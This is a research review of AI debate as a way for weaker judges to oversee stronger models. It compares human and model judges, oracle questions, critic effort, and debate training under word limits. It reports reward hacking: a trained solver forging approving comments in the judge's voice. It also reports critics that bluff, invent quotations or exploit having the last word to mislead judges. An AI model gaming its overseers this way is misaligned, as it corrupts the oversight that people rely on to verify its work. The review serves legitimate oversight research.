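*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) followed up an earlier study by having new writers produce a counter-argument to each of its arguments. Sixteen judges, chosen for their performance in a pilot, judged once after the arguments and again after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

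| Incentive to abstain | Material besides the story | Correct at first judgment | Correct at second judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Extracts only | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Weak | Extracts and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Strong | Extracts only | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Strong | Extracts and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Under the strong incentive, judges improved on their second judgment by about the same amount whether or not they had seen any counter-arguments, so the improvement probably came from looking again.

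Michael and colleagues obtained a better result a year later with questions from the same collection. Their debaters were mostly members of a university debating team, and their judges could not open the story at all. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

The consultancy judges did worse despite seeing more evidence. The rules doubled the single consultant's limits so that each round allowed the same total amount of text in both protocols. Consultancies also lasted longer, averaging 4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7 for debates. By the end, consultants had revealed 5.8% of the story and debaters 3.5%. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

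### Whether budget explains the difference

The limits in the three experiments were as follows.

| | One turn | Two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | Judge decides when to stop, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Text per side | 500 characters plus extracts | The same, plus the counter-argument and its extracts | 750 characters a turn, including quotations |
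| Quotation per side | Up to 750 characters | Up to 750 characters, plus more with the counter-argument | Up to 250 characters a turn |
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes per judgment | Only what the debaters quote |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes, every round |
| Comparison | Same material without arguments | Same material without arguments | A single adviser, wrong half the time |

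The quotation limit can't explain the better result in the later experiment. An average debate there revealed just under 1,000 characters, while the two sides in the one-turn experiment could quote up to 1,500 between them. The number of rounds is also a weak explanation, since the later debates averaged 2.7 rounds, not many more than two, and going from one turn to two had made no difference.

Whether the debaters expect a reply may matter more. Michael and colleagues point out that their debates could always go another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure. By contrast, the two-turn experiment reused opening arguments from the one-turn study, whose writers had never expected a reply. Similarly, in Demski's scoring game, a debater gains by lying if the debate is likely enough to end before the opponent can respond. On this account, the possibility of another round is the important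 part of the budget, even if the judge never asks for one.

But the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. Judges who can skim a story may have little use for arguments about it. Parrish and colleagues also tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen extracts, whereas Michael and colleagues tested whether two advocates are better than one. The later experiment had no judges who saw only the quotations, so the quotations alone may account for some of the 84%.

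The debates in the later experiment also can't show how much an extra round helps, because judges decided when to stop and presumably kept going on the harder questions. But in a third of the debates that judges got wrong (about eight of 24), they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait one more round in such cases. If that had corrected all eight verdicts and made no others wrong, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and extra rounds would have helped with that only if the debater then found it.

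### What changes with newer models

Some of the 2023 debates used GPT-4 as the debater, and these showed no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 had the same limits as the human debaters, but its two sides together supplied only 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 for humans, and often repeated earlier quotations. Judges let these debates run longer, to 3.8 rounds on average, but still saw only about half as much evidence as in the human debates. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, who did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

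We can infer little about current systems from those weaknesses, and human debaters are no longer a good stand-in for them either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, apparently because they could produce more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. A cap of 750 characters might therefore remove much of a current model's advantage over a person. But the experiments measured persuasion, and a more persuasive model could have that advantage on either side of a debate.

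In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about COVID-19 claims for three rounds, during which human judges could ask questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was large among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, but smaller and not statistically significant among sceptics.

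In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%. The improvement is statistically significant, but with only about 90 judges in the debate group, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Most language models that judged the same debates showed no comparable gain. Human judges also did better than model judges under every protocol in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

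In the same experiment, the researchers combined the verdicts of several people by a vote weighted by confidence, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further. A judging budget may therefore be better used on extra independent judges than on extra discussion, which fits the wide disagreement among Ought's judges.

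More scrutiny can also make people surer without making them more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always right. Some participants read arguments for both answers before questioning the model freely. Reading the arguments gave no overall advantage, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were false. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people consulted a model on factual questions. People who conversed with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly, though harder questions may have led to longer conversations.

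Rahman and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, and the Claude debates all had the same length, so neither experiment shows the effect of a larger or smaller budget. The closest thing to a controlled test of length comes from research on persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI models argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory, randomly varied how the models argued, and measured how far belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

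| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| First study: standard, about 1,230 words from the AI | 10.9 points |
| First study: concise, about 590 words | 13.8 points |
| First study: no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |
| Second study: standard | 14.6 points |
| Second study: one tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 points |
| Second study: conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 points |

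Halving the length did not detectably weaken the effect, and a single message preserved roughly four fifths of it. Removing evidence and argument eliminated most of the effect. As with Ought's rebuttals, what the AI could say mattered more than how much it could say. However, the first study could reliably detect only a loss of more than about half the standard effect, so it could have missed a moderate loss from shortening.

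These conversations also had no second debater. The AI always argued against the conspiracy theory, so a larger fall in belief counted as success. In a debate, a dishonest side works under the same word limit, and a shorter limit could hurt the honest side more if a lie takes one sentence and its refutation takes five. To measure that effect, an experiment would have to randomly assign debates to different word limits and compare the judges' accuracy.

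## Experiments that vary the budget with fixed language models

When a language model does the judging, researchers can easily rerun the same debate under many different limits. In the experiments below, researchers varied how much the judge could check, how many rounds the debaters had, or how hard the critic searched for errors, without retraining the models.

### Letting the judge ask a few questions

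The most direct test of the judge's budget is the 2026 experiment *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*. It used page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, written by Claude Opus 4.6, and 106 generated questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The right answer was that the blockade had strengthened it, because the Compact learned to smelt iron and the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer was based mainly on the Compact losing its supply of tin and having to develop a costly, inferior substitute.

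Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. Both debaters had read the description of the world, and each made three statements. The judge was either a third copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and it saw only the transcript. Before deciding, it could ask an oracle whether the description supported particular assertions from the debate. The oracle, another copy of the larger model, answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

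The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if every debate were independent.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% (0.9–4.1%) | 18.6% (14.7–23.2%) |
| 1 | 8.8% (6.2–12.4%) | 21.4% (17.2–26.2%) |
| 2 | 9.4% (6.7–13.1%) | 26.1% (21.6–31.2%) |
| 5 | 5.3% (3.4–8.4%) | 23.0% (18.7–27.9%) |
| 20 | 0.0% (0–9.0%), 39 debates only | Not tested |

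Both judges did worse with one, two or five questions than with none. But the debates were not independent, because three of them shared each debated question. In the worst case, the three would always end the same way, so the experiment would in effect contain 106 debates instead of 318, and the intervals would be about 1.7 times as wide. Even then, two questions would have raised the 70B judge's error rate by between 1 and 14 percentage points, so the harm to that judge is probably real. In the same worst case, the 70B judge's increase with five questions could be chance, and so could all of the 8B judge's increases.

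The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that a large budget helps, because it covers only 39 debates. A judge with the 1.9% error rate found with no questions would get all 39 right about 48% of the time. A judge with the error rate found with five questions would do so about 12% of the time.

### How true answers misled the judge

The author read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions to the oracle but wrongly with them. In about 60% of these cases for the 70B judge, the oracle had undermined the honest side. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". The oracle answered "no", which made an essentially true claim look false.

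The 8B judge usually went wrong in another way. In about 80% of its cases, it asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest side, and took the "yes" as a reason to believe that side's whole argument. In the blockade debate, for example, a judge might ask whether the Confederacy had kept control of the mountain passes. A "yes" would be compatible with either answer to the debate question, but it would make the dishonest debater look reliable.

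An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average with extra information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. The 70B judge was right 98.1% of the time before it asked anything. If its confidence matched its accuracy, it should have changed its verdict only for an answer about 50 times as likely if the honest side were wrong as if it were right. A "no" about an undisputed payment is much weaker evidence than that, so the judge gave a single answer far too much weight. Its accuracy also had much more room to fall than to rise, because 312 of its initial verdicts were correct and only six were wrong.

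A toy model shows how a judge like this could do worse with a few checks and better with many. Suppose the judge is wrong 2% of the time without checks, but once it has made any, it sides with whichever debater most of them support. Each check has an independent 10% chance of supporting the wrong side. With one check the judge is wrong 10% of the time, and the same is true with two if it guesses when they disagree. With five it is wrong only 0.9% of the time, and with 20 almost never. The 70B judge's results roughly follow this pattern, although five questions helped it less than the model predicts, possibly because its mistakes were not independent. A judge that picks one irrelevant question may well pick another.

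The author was unsure how much to conclude from the results. The misleading "no" answers seem to come more from a badly designed oracle than from a flaw in debate, and a stronger judge might choose better questions. The 8B model may have been too weak to judge, and the 70B model too weak to argue convincingly for a false answer. The author ran out of money for computing before testing any of this. But people also misread fact-checks and trust speakers who get irrelevant details right, so better models may not remove the problem entirely.

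### Adding rounds

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* includes an early test of extra rounds in debates about QuALITY stories, which the judges could not read. GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides of 400 questions for between one and six rounds. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high but did not improve.

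Consultancy, by contrast, improved with more rounds. Advisers became less persuasive over time, especially those defending a wrong answer, and the researchers suspected that asking more questions made the judge less deferential. Each extra round of consultancy let the judge ask another question, while extra rounds of debate added only speeches. But letting judges ask questions in debates didn't help. Human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, and model judges did slightly worse with them. Perhaps a judge's questions matter less when an opponent is already raising objections.

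Extra rounds also help little if the debaters add nothing new. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had used evidence badly. The story often contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater didn't quote it and sometimes repeated an earlier quotation instead.

GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only quotations, less accurately when it saw quotations with arguments, and least accurately when it saw only arguments. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story, so the judge could rely on verified quotations without checking them itself. The arguments were not verified, which gave the dishonest side more room to invent things.

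Model judges also favoured longer arguments when the researchers told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, so the researchers capped each debater at 150 words a round in the main experiments. People may be less swayed by length. One of the pilot experiments with human judges compared arguments of 80–110 words with ones of 300–350, and accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all the debate experiments with GPT-4 models.

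Two other uses of the budget worked better than extra rounds. The first was best-of-N sampling for both debaters, in which the researchers generated up to 16 candidates for each speech and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. As the number of candidates grew, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, where no opponent used the same method to argue back. The second was repeated judging. GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate three times, and taking the majority verdict cut its errors by 19%, but more votes did not reduce them further. In consultancy, majority voting slightly lowered accuracy, presumably because the repeated verdicts shared the same mistake.

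### When the judge can see everything

When the judge can't read the story being debated, debate may help mainly by showing it parts of the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge that lacks skill instead of information. The study used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. On most of these, the judge had all the information the debaters had. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the researchers compared each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered without one.

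| Judge | Effect of debate on text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse than answering alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse than answering alone |

The difference was not significant on the image questions either. The one positive result is weak evidence, since one comparison in twenty would reach that level of significance even if debate had no effect. Debate consistently beat consultancy, but the adviser in the consultancies was wrong half the time.

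Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. Having debaters speak at the same time rather than in turn also made little difference, and generating four candidate speeches instead of one didn't noticeably help. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either had no effect on their accuracy or lowered it. The researchers suggested that weak judges might be replacing the debaters' better reasoning with their own.

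Some of the judges' mistakes explain why another round would not have helped. In 11 of 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly, the verdict came from errors in the judge's own logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge did not use the point.

These two studies from 2024 used models that are now far behind the best ones. The models were trained to be honest and helpful but not to debate. Their training in honesty and helpfulness may have made them poor liars. Models trained to debate might learn to use later rounds better, or to stall, as dishonest debaters can in theory.

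### Adding a critic and making it try harder

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) varied the effort of each participant separately. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and in some versions the proposer then replied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean).

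For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to Claude and cost about $500 a question. They could then calculate what would have happened if the critic had written *m* critiques and used the one that most lowered the judge's estimate. If the 50 critiques are ranked from least damaging (1) to most damaging (50), the chance that this critic uses the critique with rank *r* is

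(*r*/50)^*m* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*m*.

With *m* = 1, the critic is equally likely to use any critique. With *m* = 10, it uses the most damaging critique 18% of the time and one of the five most damaging 65% of the time. The researchers treated the proposer the same way, with up to 20 attempts, and measured how often its final solution was correct.

Without a critic, selecting the LiveCodeBench solutions that the judge rated highest raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions, which is an example of reward hacking. Adding a critic prevented this, and also helped on the Lean proofs. Letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the replies made the judge more likely to accept wrong proofs. The judge had to predict whether a proof would pass the Lean checker without running it,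 so it probably had little to check a confident reply against.

The researchers also checked whether the proposer could have made better use of the same amount of text. They gave it extra thinking space equal to the longest combined critique and reply. Debate worked better than this extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but worse on the Lean proofs.

On average, a critic that used the best of ten critiques produced about the same accuracy as one that didn't select its critiques. But the extra effort helped on half of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, mostly because it made the critic more likely to find a specific input on which the program failed. On one question where no critic could find such an input, the extra effort lowered accuracy because it produced objections that were more persuasive but no better founded.

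One of the successful critiques correctly rejected a formula but miscalculated the answer itself. The problem asked for the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a tree with *N* branches of length *M*, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which happens to give the right answer of 20 for the sample case of two branches of length two. A weak critique tried two branches of length one, miscalculated the answer as 6, and found that the formula agreed. A strong critique tried the same case, calculated 4, and declared the formula wrong. The judge put the probability that the solution was correct at 0.59 after the weak critique and 0.0 after the strong one. The true answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first end and then an average of four to reach the other. The judge evidently didn't check the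 strong critique's figure.

Even when the critic was not selecting, each solution's score was an average over all 50 critiques, so the results do not show that a single critique is enough. In a follow-up, one of the researchers compared averaging over several critiques with picking the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on LiveCodeBench with replies. A developer with a budget for ten critiques might therefore do better to have the judge score the solution after each one and average the scores.

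Arcadia Alignment describes the results on critic effort as inconclusive, because the method cannot detect small gains. To save money, the researchers also turned off Claude's hidden reasoning, so critics looked for errors as they wrote. They often announced a flaw, then found it wasn't one. By the time they found a real error, the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that could reason before writing might make better use of extra effort.

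### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues asked when a critic helps. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge, on programming problems and the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The table compares debate with consultancy in which the adviser defends its own answer. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

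| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
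| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection. Judges in these pairs scored within three points of the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. A critic can therefore reduce the total amount of checking even though it increases the nominal budget.

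Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. The gain also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better in consultancy.

Almost all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first message. In the pairs where debate helped, removing the later speeches left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, consultancy with a second adviser still did worse than debate, so the gain there probably came from the independent check rather than the extra computation.

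This seems to conflict with the Arcadia Alignment results, in which replies to the critic often helped. The critics' different instructions may explain the conflict. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, so there was often no objection to a correct answer. The Arcadia Alignment critics had to attack every solution and could not concede, so correct solutions needed a defense.

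A critic that is allowed to agree is also less adversarial. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online summary of the study, objected that the set-up was closer to an assisted grader than to debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a critic that is trying to mislead the judge. Before using debate on a new kind of task, the researchers recommend measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

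### How accurate a check has to be

If a judge lets a new piece of evidence overrule its own verdict, the judge becomes as accurate as that evidence. The 70B judge was right 98.1% of the time unaided in the fictional worlds, so a single oracle answer would have been worth following only if it pointed to the honest side more often than that. An unreliable oracle can't do this. Even a perfectly reliable oracle can't if the judge asks about something irrelevant, because a fact that fits both answers points to the right one only about half the time. For the same reason, a critic has to be more accurate than the judge if the judge simply adopts its opinion.

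A judge who checks each alleged error, as in cross-examination, can benefit from a much less accurate critic. If the critic is wrong nine times in ten, the engineer would make nine wasted checks for each error found, but that may still be far less work than reading the whole bridge calculation.

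## Experiments that train models under limits on rebuttal

The models in those experiments did not change from one debate to the next, so a critic could not learn which false objections the judge tended to accept. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score is a judge's verdict, each debater learns whatever wins that verdict within the rules. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model under strong training will exploit the flaws of any fixed source of reward, however intelligent that source is, unless something in the process prevents this.

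Best-of-N selection, which Arcadia Alignment used as a low-compute substitute for training, can only choose among answers that the model already produces. It also treats each question separately, so it cannot show a model learning a trick that works on every question. Such tricks may be easier to learn than the task itself. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their mathematics problems, skill at solving problems carried over to new ones much less well, but the drop was smaller for skill at winning the judge's approval. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

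After training a model through debate, the developer keeps only its ability to write a first answer and discards the critiques and rebuttals. The refutation budget therefore applies only during training, and users never see the debate. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, as long as the first answers become more accurate.

### Earlier training experiments

In 2023, Anthropic published a progress update on training models to debate. Its models had failed to engage with each other's arguments over several rounds, so Anthropic had each debater give an opening statement without seeing the other's. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first debate training that made judges more accurate.

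Both projects used two-answer questions about QuALITY stories and assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. These experiments can show whether training helps a judge choose between two answers, but not whether it makes a model more likely to give the right answer, because the debaters never chose their own.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In the Google DeepMind study of August 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its answer. A solver wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic argued that it was wrong. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles with different instructions, and training updated it for both at once. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. Alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The solver's accuracy started slightly below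 that level and soon exceeded it.

The researchers compared three formats:

- **Solution only:** the judge reads the solution and decides whether its final answer is right.
- **Solution and critique:** the judge also reads an objection from the critic.
- **Solution, critique and rebuttal:** the solver replies to the critic before the judge decides.

The judge voted eight times on each transcript. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for breaking word limits or formatting rules. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress and to reward the solver directly for correctness in a separate training run. That run gave an approximate upper limit on what training with a judge's rewards could achieve.

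They measured judge quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *TP* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right. A lenient judge accepts 73 of the right answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. A stricter judge accepts 58 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Both judges are right 78% of the time, but the lenient judge scores 0.29 and the stricter one 0.51. The researchers treated a fall in the coefficient during training as the sign of reward hacking by either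 side.

### What debate gained

The table shows the highest accuracy of the solver's answers on the held-back problems.

| How the solver was rewarded | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the 4.7 percentage points that replacing the judge with correct answers would have gained over the solution-only format. Debate gained 2.1 points over that format, or about 45% of the gap.

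The percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the same gain would be about 65% of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Those attempts mostly succeed or fail together, depending on how hard the problem is.

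The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. In the solution-only format, judge quality fell steadily and the solver's accuracy declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, judge quality held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers need the correct answers to tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training, but those who have the answers have little need for a judge. For developers without them, a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

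In the solution-only format, the solver used the crude trick of approving its own work in comments written in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for the afternoon's typing. The solver answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain. This count is right only if letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. But letter 9 may have been typed already, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters, so the correct answer is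 704. The solver followed its mistake with made-up endorsements, including "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer.

With a critic present, the solver stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and these objections often convinced the judge. It also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, but these complaints rarely won a majority of the votes.

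In tests without training, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that starts near the judge's level can improve as a critic during training, so a test at the start may underestimate how much it will eventually help. In the Google DeepMind study, the critic seemed to improve for roughly the first quarter of training and the solver for the first 40%.

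Whether the critic keeps learning may also matter. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic worked no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment had found no measurable gain from making the critic try harder, but its solver could not gradually learn the blind spots of a fixed critic.

### Limits on the critic's words

Debate worked only after the researchers limited what the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic nearly always won and the solver's accuracy collapsed. This would be expected if the critic wins whether or not the solution is right, because the solver then gets the same low score for right and wrong answers and can't learn from it.

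The researchers did one training run each with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They report similar training dynamics and peak accuracy at all three limits, and no more variation between the debate runs than between repeated runs of the solution-only format. They therefore pooled the results and gave no separate accuracy figures. With only one run per limit, they could easily have missed a modest difference between 50 and 150 words.

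With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers did not report any limits between 150 words and no limit, so the point at which training breaks down is unknown. It probably depends on the judge, since a judge less impressed by length could presumably tolerate longer critiques.

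These limits applied only to the text the judge could see. The critic could reason privately at any length before writing, so, as in cross-examination, it had much more room to find errors than to describe them.

The approach works well when an error is easy to point to. One problem asked for the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The solver found a lower limit for an intermediate quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that a certain cubic equation has only one real root at this value, while the problem needs three positive ones. The objection was correct, although the solver's answer of about 15.86 was close to the true minimum of about 15.97. The critic did not prove the claim about the roots, and the judge spent several pages checking before ruling the solution wrong.

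The judge must also be able to reject a bad objection. In another debate, the solver correctly found both values of *x* that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of contradicting itself over the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through the algebra and saw that the solver had handled this case properly.

Kenton and colleagues warn that a short word limit may not leave the critic enough room to explain a subtle flaw clearly to the judge, even where a longer explanation would help. If the judge then accepts the flawed solution, training rewards the flaw. The limit therefore keeps out some legitimate arguments along with empty rhetoric. The researchers did not measure how many real errors went unexplained for lack of space.

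Another experiment suggests that explaining errors to the judge is harder than finding them. The researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. When they rewarded the critic for its own verdict on each solution, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too inconsistent to provide a clear signal or too reluctant to change its mind, problems that a larger search budget would not solve.

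In a version without a critic, the solver had to write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary solution-only format and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that meeting the format took effort away from the mathematics.

### Adding a rebuttal

The researchers expected extra rounds to matter more to a judge that could not solve the problems itself. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Judge quality then held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. The solver's accuracy followed the same order.

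Training against the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced almost the same accuracy as training against the normal judge with only a critique. Judge quality started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a poor judge still slows learning.

In preliminary runs, the normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, apparently because the critique had already kept its quality stable. Elasky and colleagues had also found little benefit from later speeches in tests without training, but they cautioned in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that this was not evidence that rebuttals are useless in training. The results with the weakened judge justify that caution.

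The debates were less encouraging than the accuracy figures. The critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and put its claims in bold and capitals. Its valid objections were mainly about copying mistakes. The solver's rebuttals also used bold text, capitals and accusations.

In one debate, the solver correctly solved a pair of equations, *y* = ¾*x* and *x*^*y* = *y*^*x*. The critic named no error but urged the judge to look carefully at a derivative. The solver replied that the derivative was standard and the criticism baseless, and the judge accepted the solution. The reply led to the right verdict, but it contained little that the judge could not have found in the original solution.

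Adding the rebuttal also let the solver speak last instead of the critic, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of an extra round from the benefit of the critic no longer having the last word. Researchers could tell them apart by adding a closing speech by the critic and checking whether the advantage remains.

### When the critic exploits the judge

A concurrent experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, included a format in which the critic had a closing speech. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model debated harder problems from a standard mathematics collection, and a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged. The solver became more accurate during training. With this judge, the solver did better in debate than when it argued alone, but worse than when training rewarded correct answers directly.

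In the format with a rebuttal and a closing speech, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often agreed with the solver in its first speech and then declared the solution wrong in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, took longer to be misled by such attacks.

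The solver could keep improving because training compared its attempts at the same problem with one another. If the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, most correct solutions lose, but they still score better on average than wrong ones, so training favours them. This advantage would disappear if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected both kinds equally often. That may be why accuracy rose in this experiment but collapsed when the Google DeepMind critic had no word limit and almost always won.

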